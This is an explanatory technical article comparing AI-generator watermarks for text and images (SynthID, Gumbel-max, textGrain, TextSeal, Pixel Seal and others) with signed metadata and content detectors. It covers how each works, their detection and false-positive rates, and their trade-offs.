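# Watermarks built into AI generators versus detectors for finished content: how each works, what blocks adoption, and who gains

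## Ways to tell that content came from an AI system

People often cannot tell AI-generated text, images, audio and video from human work. Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, lists reasons they might need to, including scams, disinformation, college admissions, evidence in court, and AI developers' wish to avoid training new models on the output of old ones, which can make the new ones worse. There are two broad ways to check. The company that runs a generator can build a hidden mark (a watermark) into its output and test for it later. Or somebody with no link to the company can examine the finished content for traces that machines tend to leave.

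### How a generator makes its choices

Watermarks live in the random part of generation, so it helps to see where chance comes in. A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom *Watermarking text in LLM outputs* quotes, put the total for OpenAI's GPT at about 100,000 in 2022. At each step the model takes all the text so far (the user's request plus whatever the model has already written) and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. If token $i$ has the score $s_i$, its probability is

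$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

which makes every probability positive and the total exactly one. The software then draws one token at random, with those probabilities as the odds, adds it to the text and starts over.

*How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". "Sugary" is a very unlikely next word, while "overcast" and "grey" would both fit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "grey" a probability of 0.5 and "overcast" 0.3, and that all other words share the remaining 0.2. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number under 0.5 produces "grey", and one from 0.5 up to 0.8 produces "overcast". A text watermark uses choices like this, where most readers would not care which word they got.

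Image generators such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney start from random noise, like the static on an old television. The model edits the noise step by step, guided by the user's prompt, until a picture emerges. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt, so there is room for choice here too.

Entropy measures how much real choice the model has at a given step. The usual formula, in bits, is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$. Two equally likely words give one bit. If one word has a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01, the entropy drops to about 0.08 bits. After "2 + 2 =" it is usually close to zero, because "4" has nearly all the probability. Such low entropy leaves almost no room for a watermark. In Srinivasan's examples, a children's story can go in countless directions, working code leaves the model less freedom, and an exact copy of the Declaration of Independence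 leaves it none.

Fritz (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content*, a study for the European Commission, notes that current text watermarks can carry only a few bits of hidden information, while images, audio and video can hold longer messages. Fritz adds that if a model always gives exactly the same output, nobody can reliably embed a mark without distorting that output.

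A secret value called the key sets a watermark's pattern, and only people who have the key can detect the watermark. Some text watermarks slightly change the probabilities of the words a model might choose. Others, including Claude's, change only the source of the random numbers used to choose them. Anthropic compares this to a board game in which the players read their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die, starting far down the sequence at, say, the 1,012,845th digit. The game plays the same way, but someone who has a record of the moves and knows the starting digit, which serves as the key, can check whether the moves match the digits. Ten rolls of a fair die would match ten prescribed numbers about once in 60 million games, so a full match is hard to attribute to luck.

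Text gives a less exact match than that, because many steps leave no choice of word and people edit what they copy. Claude's watermark also combines the key with the last few words before each choice, so the same key may lead to "grey" in one sentence and "overcast" in the next. Image watermarks use keys as well. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the key as a string of secret bits that only the trusted parties hold, and assumes that the method itself may be public.

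### Four ways of identifying AI content

The provider, meaning the company or group that offers the AI system to others, normally adds a generator watermark while the model is producing the content. With text, the job falls to the provider because most schemes need the model's internal scores, as *PostMark* (2024) points out, and a company that sells access to a model generally keeps those scores private.

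An added watermark goes into a finished text, image, audio or video file, and whoever adds it does not need the model that generated the file. *PostMark*, for example, selects words that suit the meaning of a finished text and then uses a second model to work them in. For images, software changes the pixels by amounts too small to see.

Signed metadata attaches a record of origin to a file without changing the words or pixels. The signing software computes a hash, a short code that depends on the file's exact contents, and uses a private key to add a digital signature to the hash and the record. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed them and that nothing has changed since. Most watermarks use a single secret key instead of a pair. The usual format for signed metadata is C2PA, named after the industry coalition behind it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity.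 It works well for images and structured documents but badly for chat text, because a user who copies a paragraph out of a document leaves the record behind.

A content detector estimates whether AI made a piece of content by examining only the finished content, which needs no mark. Commercial detectors for text include GPTZero and Pangram. In explaining how such tools differ from its watermark, Anthropic mentions the "tells" of AI prose, such as frequent use of the construction "this isn't X, it's Y" and overuse of the word "quietly".

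*Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), the Commission's companion study on text, lists logging as another method. The provider stores everything its system writes and searches the store for close matches to a suspect passage. Logging works without any mark, but it still depends on the provider, and Puccetti sees a conflict with EU users' right to have their data erased.

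Writers in this field use terms inconsistently, especially "content-based," which can mean either marks that someone adds to finished content or detectors that need no mark. Srinivasan uses "post-hoc" for detectors, while Cao and colleagues use it for watermarks added after generation. Somebody has to add a watermark before the content spreads, whereas a detector requires no preparation of the content. In what follows, "added watermark" means a mark added to finished content, and "content detector" means a detector that needs no mark.

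| Method | Who must act | When | What the checker needs | What a positive result shows | What a negative result shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator watermark | Whoever runs the model, normally the provider | During generation | Usually the key, or a checking service from someone who holds it | That provider's model probably wrote or processed some of the content | No readable mark from that provider; AI may still have made the content |
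| Added watermark | Anyone with the finished file, such as a provider, publisher or platform | After generation | The matching detector and usually its key | Someone with the marking tool probably marked the file; AI origin follows only if they mark AI content alone | No readable mark of that kind; AI may still have made the content |
| Signed metadata | The company whose generator, camera or editing software signs the file | When the software creates or exports the file | The file with its record intact, and a signer the checker trusts | The signer vouched for this record and the file has not changed since | The record is missing or broken; AI may still have made the content |
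| Content detector | Only the checker | Any time after generation | The content and the detection tool | The content resembles known AI output | The content does not resemble the AI output that the tool can recognise; AI may still have made it |

People are most likely to go wrong with the last column, because a missing mark never shows that a human wrote something. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists many ways Claude's own output can end up without a detectable mark. The passage may be very short, someone may have paraphrased it or mixed it into other writing, or it may come from a model that predates the marking. Taking a screenshot of an image strips its metadata. A test for Claude's watermark also cannot detect text from another company's model, which would use a different key and perhaps a different method.

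A positive result for Claude's watermark does not distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. A translation by Claude carries the mark throughout, even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chose every word. Light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's choices in the text for a detector to find the mark.

Access to these checks also varies. As of December 2026, Anthropic offers a free public tool for reading its signed metadata, but it limits the text watermark test to selected organisations, including regulators, news media, fact-checkers and researchers.

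### How often the tests are wrong

Watermark tests and content detectors both typically produce a score, and someone has to choose the score at which the tool flags content. The true positive rate is the share of marked content that a watermark test correctly flags, or the share of AI-made content that a detector correctly flags. The false positive rate is the share of human work that a detector wrongly flags, or the share of unmarked content, including text from a rival company's AI, that a watermark test wrongly flags.

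Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the test for OpenAI's text watermark catches about 80% of marked 200-token passages at a false positive target of 1%. At those rates, it would flag about 800 of 1,000 marked passages of that length and about 10 of 1,000 unmarked ones.

Even when a test has a low false positive rate, the share of its flags that are wrong depends on how common marked text is. Suppose a publisher checks 10,000 passages, 500 of which carry the mark. The test finds 400 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,500, or 95 passages. Nearly one flag in five is then wrong, even though the false positive rate is exactly as advertised. If only 50 passages carried the mark, wrong flags would outnumber right ones by more than two to one.

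A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more marked text. Puccetti reports that research customarily uses a false positive rate of 1%, but adds that a provider with heavy traffic might want fewer than one wrong flag in a million. Srinivasan doubts that even 1% is good enough for spam filtering or schools. Longer passages help because each additional free choice adds a little evidence. According to Puccetti, marking techniques perform much worse on passages shorter than roughly 30 to 50 words.

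### Strength of signal and the need for cooperation

The software engineer Sean Goedecke asks why a company could not skip the watermark and check whether its model would have predicted the words in a suspect text. That check would flag more human writing by mistake, because a person is far more likely to write like a model such as Claude by accident than to reproduce its watermark. The set of all answers a model might give is vastly larger than the set of watermarked answers, and some human writing falls into the larger set.

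According to Fritz, a good watermark test also keeps its false positive rate low for all content that arose independently of the mark, without assumptions about how people write or draw. A content detector lacks this protection and may repeatedly flag a writer whose style resembles a model's. Puccetti grades methods for text on a five-point scale and places watermarking one step above detectors for accuracy. The grades are Puccetti's own judgment, but the study also cites evidence that detectors that do well on curated test sets do worse in real use.

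For a long time, though, hardly any company provided the stronger signal for text. Aaronson proposed a watermark in 2022, and OpenAI had a working prototype that November. By October 2024 Google had put one into its Gemini chatbots, the first deployment at scale that it knew of. Adoption for images began a little earlier, and OpenAI started attaching C2PA records to pictures from its DALL-E 3 generator in 2024. Adoption widened with EU transparency rules that took effect on 2 August 2026. That month, *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic's new models would mark their text to comply. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* set out the company's own plan in October and described text watermarking and its detection as early technologies with significant limitations.

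A generator watermark gives the stronger signal, but it exists only if the provider has built it in, and reading it usually requires that provider's help. A content detector can examine material from any source without the provider's cooperation, but it can only show that the material resembles AI output. The choice between them depends on how many providers cooperate and, where they don't, on how far such a resemblance can be trusted as evidence.

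## How a watermark is built into a generator

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) splits a text watermark into three parts. The first turns the key and the last few tokens into a seed, a number that looks random to anyone without the key but is always the same for the same key and tokens. The second uses the seed to help pick the next token. The third is a formula that scores how well a finished text agrees with the key. Anyone with the key can recompute every seed from the text, so the basic test doesn't need the model. The designs below mostly share the seed step and differ in how the seed affects the choice of token.

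### Green and red words

The easiest design to follow is the green-list method, which Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) introduced in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. At each step, the software uses the key and the preceding tokens to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list (*STAMP Your Content*, 2025). It adds a fixed bonus, usually written $\delta$, to the score of every green token before the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It then draws a token as usual, but green tokens are now more likely. The lists change at every step, so "overcast" may be green in one sentence and red in the next.

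Adding $\delta$ to a score multiplies that token's weight by $e^{\delta}$, which is about 7.4 when $\delta$ is 2. In the earlier weather sentence, "grey" has a probability of 0.5, "overcast" has 0.3 and all other words share 0.2. If "overcast" is green, "grey" is red and the remaining 0.2 is split evenly between green and red words, the bonus raises "overcast" to about 0.62 and lowers "grey" to about 0.14. The bonus has much less effect where the model is nearly certain. A red token at 0.99 drops only to 0.93 even if every alternative is green.

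To test a text, the detector rebuilds the lists from the key and counts the green tokens. It then computes

$$z = \frac{G - gT}{\sqrt{T\,g(1-g)}}$$

where $G$ is the number of green tokens, $T$ is the number of tokens altogether and $g$ is the green share of the vocabulary. Luck alone would produce about $gT$ green tokens, and the bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation of that count. So $z$ gives the surplus of green tokens in standard deviations.

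Suppose a passage has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green for each token, and 130 of the tokens are green. An unmarked passage of that length would have 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.07, so $z$ is 4.24. Only about one unmarked passage in 90,000 would score that high.

Now suppose the passage consists mostly of facts or exact code, and the model had a free choice at only 40 of the 200 tokens. If 65% of those are green, they contribute 26. Half of the other 160 tokens fall on the green list by chance, contributing 80. The expected count is 106, which gives a $z$ of 0.85, and about one unmarked passage in five would score at least that high. The watermark is as strong as before at the free tokens, but the forced tokens dilute it. A detector that could somehow count only the 40 free tokens would get a $z$ of 1.90, which is better but still too weak to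 justify accusing a student.

The threshold for $z$ sets the false positive rate, but *BiMark* (2025) points out that the share of watermarked passages the detector misses depends on the entropy of the model's output.

The method can also make the text worse. In the near-certain example above, the bonus raised the chance of some other token from 1% to 7%, which matters if the other tokens are wrong answers to a sum. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that a short green list and a large bonus make a very strong mark even in short texts, but that stronger marks may distort the writing. They partly avoided this with beam search, in which the software tracks several possible continuations and keeps the best. With beam search and a $\delta$ of 2, the average $z$ passed 5 after 35 tokens.

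### Keyed random numbers in place of a bias

Aaronson's proposal of 2022 does without the bonus. It gives every candidate token $v$ a number $r_v$ between 0 and 1, computed from the key, the preceding tokens and the candidate itself. The model then writes the token with the largest value of

$$r_v^{1/p_v}$$

where $p_v$ is the model's own probability for that token. Say "grey" has a probability of 0.6 and "overcast" 0.4, and the key gives them the numbers 0.5 and 0.7. The values are $0.5^{1/0.6} = 0.315$ for "grey" and $0.7^{1/0.4} = 0.410$ for "overcast", so the model writes "overcast". After different words the key would give different numbers, and across many such contexts "grey" would win 60% of the time.

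Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) explain in *TextSeal2* why the power formula reproduces the model's probabilities exactly. They describe a race in which each token runs a distance of $-\ln r_v$ at a speed of $p_v$. "Overcast" runs 0.357 at speed 0.4 and finishes in 0.89. "Grey" runs 0.693 at speed 0.6 and finishes in 1.16, so "overcast" wins, as it did under the power formula. When the $r$ values are uniformly random, the distances follow an exponential distribution, and each token's chance of finishing first equals its share of the total speed. The speeds add up to one, so that share is $p_v$. The scheme is usually called Gumbel-max sampling.

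To detect the watermark, the test adds up $-\ln(1-r)$ over all the tokens. In unmarked text the $r$ values are unrelated to the words, and each token adds 1 on average. In marked text the chosen tokens tend to have large $r$ values. A choice between two equally likely words adds 1.5 on average, while a token that the model had to write still adds 1. A passage of 200 such even choices would therefore average 300, against 200 for unmarked text, whose total has a standard deviation of about 14. If only 40 of the 200 tokens were even choices and the rest were forced, the average would be 220, just 1.4 standard deviations above unmarked text. That is too small a difference for reliable detection, as with the green-list test.

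Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, state the general relation. The expected total for a marked text of $T$ tokens is at least

$$T + \left(\frac{\pi^2}{6} - 1\right) H$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the text, measured with natural logarithms. The bracket is about 0.645. Extra length helps only as far as it brings extra entropy. They also cite a large comparison from 2025 in which Gumbel-max gave the best balance of detectability and text quality, well ahead of the green-list method.

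Schemes of this sort are called distortion-free because they leave the model's word probabilities unchanged on average over keys. This guarantee is weaker than the name suggests, because a provider doesn't change its key with every answer. With a fixed key, Gumbel-max is deterministic, so the same prompt gives the same answer, even if the user asks for a new one.

The same thing can happen inside a single answer. If the last few tokens repeat an earlier run, they produce the same $r$ values, and the model may write the same word again and get stuck in a loop. Such repeats are rare in ordinary prose but less so in long reasoning texts. In reasoning texts of up to 2,048 tokens, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues found that 16% of positions repeated an earlier run of three tokens for general questions, and 34% for programming problems. One remedy is to switch the watermark off wherever a run recurs.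 This preserves the probabilities of the whole answer as well as those of each word, but slightly weakens the watermark's signal.

### A tournament between candidate words

SynthID-Text, the watermark that Google DeepMind built for Gemini, still chooses each token partly at random. A seed computed from the key and the last four tokens sets up several scoring functions, and each function gives every token a 0 or a 1. With three functions, the software draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities, often including duplicates, and pairs them at random. In each pair, the token with the higher score under the first function advances, and ties are broken at random. The four winners are paired again under the second function, the remaining two are compared under the third, and the final winner becomes the next token.

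A match between two candidates preserves the model's probabilities when averaged over all keys. Let "grey" again have probability 0.6 and "overcast" 0.4, and draw two candidates. If the key scores "overcast" 1 and "grey" 0, "overcast" wins unless both candidates are "grey", so its chance rises to $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$. If the scores are reversed, "overcast" wins only when both candidates are "overcast", so its chance falls to $0.4^2 = 0.16$. If the scores tie, as they do for half of all keys, its chance stays at 0.4. The average over keys is $(0.64 + 0.16 + 0.4 + 0.4)/4 = 0.4$, the model's original probability. With three candidates, the average is 0.412, a small distortion. Dathathri and colleagues offer larger matches as an option for providers who need a stronger mark and can accept some loss of quality.

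The detector averages the 0s and 1s that all the functions assign to the text's tokens. The average is about a half for unmarked text and higher for marked text. Each extra round of the tournament adds evidence but uses up some of the remaining entropy, so later rounds contribute less. The researchers generally used 30 rounds, which would require over a billion candidates if run literally, so they used an equivalent calculation on the probabilities instead.

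In 2024 Google tested this on live users by sending part of Gemini's traffic to a watermarked model. The researchers compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings over nearly 20 million responses and found no statistically significant difference. People who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference either. The size of the test makes it good evidence that the watermark does not make individual answers worse. The test is much weaker evidence about variety, because someone who rates one answer doesn't see how similar a second would have been. The paper acknowledges some loss of variety between responses.

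Anthropic says Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text. On six older models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, the watermark may be unreliable when a customer changes settings such as temperature, which controls how evenly probability is spread across the candidate tokens. Anthropic lists no such exception for its newer models.

All these schemes depend on the model having more than one plausible next token, which may happen less often as models improve. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer tokens, and that training on human feedback can concentrate it further. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, by Tsur, Long and colleagues, reports that a single token has a probability above 0.5 in over 90% of the distributions that language models produce.

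### Paying for the mark with variety

A provider has to trade the strength of the watermark against the variety of the answers. Detection is easiest when the key fully determines each token, but then repeated answers are identical. Reducing the key's influence allows more variety but makes the watermark harder to detect, and with no influence there is nothing to detect. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues prove that no distortion-free scheme can get more evidence from a token than the entropy the scheme removes. People notice the loss of variety when they ask for ten names for a café or a new draft of a speech.

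OpenAI's textGrain has an explicit setting for how much the watermark reduces the randomness of the model's word choices. Its first author, Xiang Li, explains the idea in Fan's (2026) China Science Daily interview, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. Suppose the model would complete "The weather today is very..." with "warm" or "cold" half the time each. For half of all keys, "warm" gets a 70% chance, and for the other half it gets 30%. The average over keys is still 50%, and with any one key the model can still write either word. An even choice has one bit of entropy and a 70/30 choice has about 0.88, so any one key reduces the randomness of this choice by about 12%.

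The provider sets this percentage in advance as the entropy budget, $\beta$. At each step, textGrain uses the key to sort the vocabulary into blocks and to fill a table with random numbers, one row to a block. It then looks for a way of pairing blocks with columns that puts as much probability as possible on the high numbers, subject to two conditions: the model's probabilities must be right on average, and the pairing must stay within the budget. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, write the budget condition as

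$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\Vert\, P^{\mathrm{blk}} \otimes \tfrac{1}{m}\mathbf{1}\right) \le \beta\, H(P)$$

The left side is how much information a column carries about the block under the pairing $\pi$. $P^{\mathrm{blk}}$ is the probabilities of the blocks, $m$ is the number of columns, and $H(P)$ is the entropy of the model's choice. The key then determines a column, and the generator uses ordinary random numbers to pick a block and a token from it. The detector rebuilds the table and checks whether the text's tokens correspond to unusually high numbers.

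OpenAI's published detection rates come from text about psychology. Rijo reports that, with a 1% target for false positives, the detector caught about 95% of 400-token passages, compared with about 80% of 200-token passages. Rates were "substantially lower" for mathematics and other material with little freedom in wording. These figures are for unedited text, and rewording lowers them quickly. OpenAI also ran its Astra model through standard benchmarks with the watermark on and found no meaningful drop in performance, according to Fan's article. In the same article, Li warns that settings tuned on English would need retuning for Chinese.

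Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that textGrain's mark is harder to detect than Aaronson's Gumbel-max mark when the model has little choice. If $\Delta$ is the chance that the model writes something other than its most likely token, their result implies that Gumbel-max becomes detectable in unedited text once the number of tokens is large compared with $1/\Delta$. TextGrain with a fixed number of columns needs a number large compared with $1/\Delta^2$. When $\Delta$ halves, a Gumbel-max detector therefore needs about twice as much text, and a textGrain detector about four times as much. They attribute the difference to the limited number of columns, not to the budget itself, and they construct a toy scheme that uses up the same entropy but remains detectable where textGrain does not. The theorem concerns very long texts with very little freedom, so it doesn't predict what happens in a 200-token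 text about psychology.

Meta's TextSeal instead uses two keys. At each step the sampler picks one at random and applies Aaronson's rule, so the model has up to two possible next words where a single key would allow one. In 6,000 side-by-side comparisons across five languages, people saw no difference in quality. To reduce the drowning-out in the 40-token example, the detector can also give more weight to tokens where several words are plausible according to a second, smaller model.

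Using two keys makes detection harder because the text doesn't show which key produced each token. For each token, the detector has to average the scores from both keys, and one of those scores is pure noise. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues calculate that this cuts the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. Since that ratio grows with the square root of the text's length, TextSeal needs roughly twice as much text as it would with a single key of the same strength.

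TextSeal2, from October 2026, merges the keys into a single set of numbers and gets its variety from fresh noise instead. It borrows the mixing formula from Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev (2026), in *AutoMark*, a project that uses AI agents to search for better watermarks:

$$x_v = \rho\, y_v + n_v\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

Here $y_v$ is the keyed number $r_v$ converted to a value on the bell curve, and $n_v$ is fresh random noise from the same curve. The software converts the mixture $x_v$ back to a number between 0 and 1, which replaces $r_v$ in Aaronson's race. There is no watermark when $\rho$ is 0, and the noise has no effect when $\rho$ is 1. Values of about 0.64, 0.81 and 0.93 use up 30%, 50% and 70% of the entropy. On three models, with equal variety between answers, TextSeal2 detected 8 to 22 percentage points more of the 100-token answers than TextSeal did.

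TextSeal2 has two keys, so a provider could publish one and keep the other. Outsiders could then run a weaker test without the provider's help. In Meta's tests, a test using only the published key detected 67% of 200-token answers at one of the stronger settings.

Keyrings, which the French company Mistral announced on 2 December 2026, also uses Aaronson's rule but varies the key between requests. The provider keeps up to 64 groups of keys, or keyrings, and picks one at random for each request, so a user who repeats a question will probably get an answer made with different keys. Adding keyrings makes the answers more varied, but the detector has to allow for every keyring that might have produced a text, which weakens the evidence for any one of them. The provider can also add AutoMark's noise.

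Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* also describes a new detector. TextOrca weights tokens according to their probability and gives a p-value, the chance that unmarked text would score as high. It is designed to err on the side of caution. It also works on other schemes' watermarks, and it caught more of TextSeal's output than TextSeal's official detector did. With a false positive target of 0.1%, TextOrca found the watermark in 91% to 95% of 256-token answers from Mistral's Large 4 model. Mistral used a computer to check the proofs of the method's guarantees.

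### When a smaller model drafts the text

Watermarking is harder to combine with speculative decoding, which many services use to generate text faster. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once. The service keeps the draft up to the first token that fails the check and replaces that token. The replacement has to come from adjusted probabilities, and reusing the draft's keyed numbers for it in the obvious way distorts the text. Earlier schemes therefore drew replacements with another key or with fresh noise, which weakens the mark. A provider can instead keep the full mark and accept fewer drafted tokens, which slows the service down.

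TextSeal2 gets around this with a property of exponential distances. When the winner of a race finishes, the distances the other runners have left are as random as those of a new race. So the software can race the other runners over their remaining distances and use the winner as the replacement, still under the same keys.

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues measured the effect on 200-token answers that the open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B gave to everyday questions. They set the false positive rate at 0.1% and compared the schemes at equal variety.

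| Scheme | Share of marked answers caught, ordinary decoding | Share caught, speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
| TextSeal | 81% | 71% |
| AutoMark's noise formula alone | 91% | 60% |
| textGrain, as Meta rebuilt it | 89% | 67% |
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% |

Most schemes have similar results in the middle column but very different results in the last one. The final tokens of the drafting rounds, usually replacements, made up 37% of the text. Under the draft's key, these tokens scored below the average for unmarked text, because a replacement is a token the draft did not choose, so they counted as evidence against a watermark. textGrain also has its own method for speculative decoding, which raised its figure to 84% but produced 5% fewer tokens per round. Meta had to rebuild textGrain because OpenAI had not published the code, and the version OpenAI runs may use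 other settings.

Subject matter affects detection at least as much as the choice of scheme. On 500 short programming problems with ordinary decoding, TextSeal2 detected 55% of answers at 256 tokens, AutoMark's formula 59% and SynthID-Text 50%. On competition mathematics with speculative decoding, TextSeal2 detected 41% at 2,048 tokens, the best result of any scheme in the test.

### Why the published rates don't make a ranking

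OpenAI's 80% and Mistral's 91% to 95% aren't directly comparable, so they don't establish that Mistral has the better watermark. OpenAI allowed ten times as many false positives, which should have made its test easier, while Mistral used longer passages, a different model and different subject matter.

A stricter false positive target can make a test miss many more marked passages. As a rough calculation, if the scores of marked and unmarked passages follow bell curves of the same width, a test that catches 80% of marked passages at a 1% false positive rate would catch only about 53% at 0.1%. Lengthening the passages from 200 tokens to Mistral's 256 would raise that to about 69%. No similar correction is possible for the model and the subject, because they determine how much freedom there was in choosing each token. *EntroBench*, by Qin, Tu and colleagues, tested eight watermarks on seven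 tasks at three levels of entropy and found that it was hard to get consistent performance from the methods across the levels.

The ranking of watermarks can easily change from one test to another, even in Meta's own papers. The TextSeal paper reports that TextSeal beats SynthID-Text at every level of variety in tests on 400-token answers from a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the table above, which comes from the same group a few months later, SynthID-Text beats TextSeal by 89% to 81% under ordinary decoding. That test used a smaller model, shorter answers, a higher temperature and a scoring formula without the extra weighting for uncertain tokens.

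A fair comparison must put several schemes through the same test at equal variety, since any of them can raise its detection rate by making answers more alike. Meta and Mistral both did this, measuring variety with Self-BLEU, which counts the phrases that repeated answers to one question have in common. Mistral found its Keyrings ahead of SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal2. Meta had found its TextSeal2 roughly level with textGrain under ordinary decoding and ahead of every scheme that kept full speed under speculative decoding. OpenAI says its textGrain "matched or exceeded" the others it tried, but gives no figures. Each company's tests put its own scheme at or near the top, so these results should carry less weight than a comparison by somebody without a scheme to promote.

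### Marks in the noise and marks in the decoder

Image generators give the provider more places to put a mark. One that Cao and colleagues list is the starting noise, which two well-known designs use. Tree-Ring, from 2023, writes a secret pattern of concentric rings into the frequencies of the noise, the coarse and fine waves that add up to it. The model then turns the noise into a picture as usual. To test a picture, the checker runs the generation steps backwards to estimate the original noise, then looks for the rings. Rings work well because they look the same after the picture is rotated.

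Gaussian Shading, from 2024, can carry a message such as a customer number. An encryption key turns the message into bits that look random, and each bit decides whether a noise value comes from the upper or lower half of the bell curve. Over many keys, the noise has exactly the usual distribution, so this is the image version of a distortion-free watermark. It also has the same weakness. If the key and the message never change, the same noise values are always positive, and pictures for the same prompt vary less.

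A typical Stable Diffusion picture starts from 16,384 noise values, enough for 64 copies of each bit in a 256-bit message. Running the generator backwards gives only a rough estimate of the noise, but taking the majority value of each bit's copies can correct the errors. If each copy came back correct only 70% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would still be right more than 99.9% of the time. This kind of watermark needs no training, but the checker needs the generator or something close to it to recover the noise.

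Stable Signature, which Meta researchers published in 2023, builds the mark into the model. Generators such as Stable Diffusion create a compressed version of a picture, which a final component, the decoder, expands into pixels. The researchers first trained two networks, one to hide bits in pictures and one to read them. Keeping only the reader, they retrained the decoder until the reader found the same 48-bit signature in every picture the decoder produced. A second training target kept these pictures close to the original decoder's output. The user's software has no separate marking step to switch off, and checking a picture requires only the reader.

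To test a picture, the reader extracts 48 bits and counts how many match the signature. If the bits from an unmarked picture behave like coin flips, 41 or more will match in about one in 3.2 million pictures. The original paper reported that the method still identified more than 90% of pictures with nine tenths cropped away, at a false positive rate below one in a million.

More recent assessments are less optimistic. In a 2025 review of the field, Cao and colleagues argue that marks made during generation hold up better than marks added to a finished picture, because they are part of how the picture is made. But they also conclude that many existing methods withstand only basic changes to an image and fail against a determined attacker, who can, for example, use a second generator to redraw the picture without the mark.

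## Marks and signed records added after generation

Google adds its image watermark after the generator has finished the picture, as Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) describe in *SynthID-Image*. They report that Google had used it on more than ten billion images and video frames. The provider adds the mark just before delivering the picture, so the model needs no change. The same software could mark a picture from any other model, or a photograph. Cao and colleagues list SynthID among the watermarks made during generation, which is true of SynthID-Text but not of the image watermark.

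### One network to hide a message, another to read it

An added watermark for images usually relies on two neural networks. The encoder takes a finished picture and a message, which is a string of bits, and works out small changes to the pixels. The decoder tries to read the message back. (It is unrelated to the decoder inside Stable Diffusion, which builds the picture.) For Meta's open system Pixel Seal, Souček, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Seal*, write the marked picture as

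$$x_w = x + \alpha\,(w \odot J(x))$$

where $x$ is the original picture, $w$ is the encoder's pattern and $\alpha$ is the overall strength. $J(x)$ is a map with high values where people are unlikely to notice a change, such as along edges, and low values in flat areas such as sky. The symbol $\odot$ means that the software multiplies the two pixel by pixel.

Meta trained the two networks together. In each round, the encoder adds a random message to a picture, and the software damages the picture as a user might, by cropping, rotating or compressing it or changing its brightness. Some other systems also add random noise. The decoder predicts the message's bits from the damaged copy, and training adjusts both networks based on its errors. JPEG compression complicates this because it rounds numbers, which hides which small changes would have reduced the errors. Pixel Seal's training applies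 real compression to the picture but skips that step when passing corrections back to the encoder.

A third network is trained to tell marked pictures from unmarked ones, and the encoder is trained to fool it. This conflicts with making the watermark readable, because fainter marks are harder for the decoder to read. Souček and colleagues therefore started with highly visible marks, at an $\alpha$ of 1, and lowered $\alpha$ to 0.2 only once the decoder could read them. When they started at 0.2, the decoder never did better than guessing.

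### How much of the message survives

Pixel Seal embeds a 256-bit message. In Meta's tests on 1,000 AI-generated pictures, the decoder read 98% of the bits correctly after compression and 91% after a combination of cropping, compression and a brightness change. Video compression causes more errors, and the decoder read 86% of the bits correctly in compressed AI-generated clips.

Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, tested Pixel Seal and several alternatives on 85 pictures. At its default strength, Pixel Seal kept 99.8% of its bits after JPEG compression at a common quality setting. That left, on average, about one wrong bit for every two pictures, and the complete message was recovered correctly from only 76.5% of the pictures.

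Those errors matter little if the checker knows which message to expect, because counting the matching bits is then enough, as with Stable Signature. Kazempourradi and colleagues required 167 of the 256 bits to match, which random bits would do less than once in a million attempts. Every compressed picture passed.

A checker who doesn't know the message needs spare bits to correct errors, and this can cause false alarms. Adobe's TrustMark uses 35 of its 100 bits for correction, and its detector reports a mark whenever the correction succeeds. A random string of 100 bits is often close enough to a valid message for the correction to succeed. In tests on four copies of each unmarked picture, the detector reported a mark in at least one copy for 5.9% to 15.3% of pictures, depending on the version of TrustMark. Comparing the same readings with an expected message produced no false matches.

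When pictures were cropped to their middle quarter, TrustMark's readings were no better than chance, while Pixel Seal, at slightly below its default strength, still read 83% of its 256 bits correctly. Cao and colleagues' criticism that added marks are vulnerable to geometric changes therefore fits TrustMark much better than Pixel Seal. Their broader claim that marks made during generation are more robust remains open, because neither this benchmark nor Google's included such marks.

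SynthID-O, a version of SynthID that Google offers to partners, carries a 136-bit message. Google tested it on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of edit. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector found 99.98% of the marks after edits of random strength and 99.72% after the most severe ones. The best rival found 90.62% and 83.37%. The lead is large, but outsiders would need to repeat the test with edits that Google did not choose.

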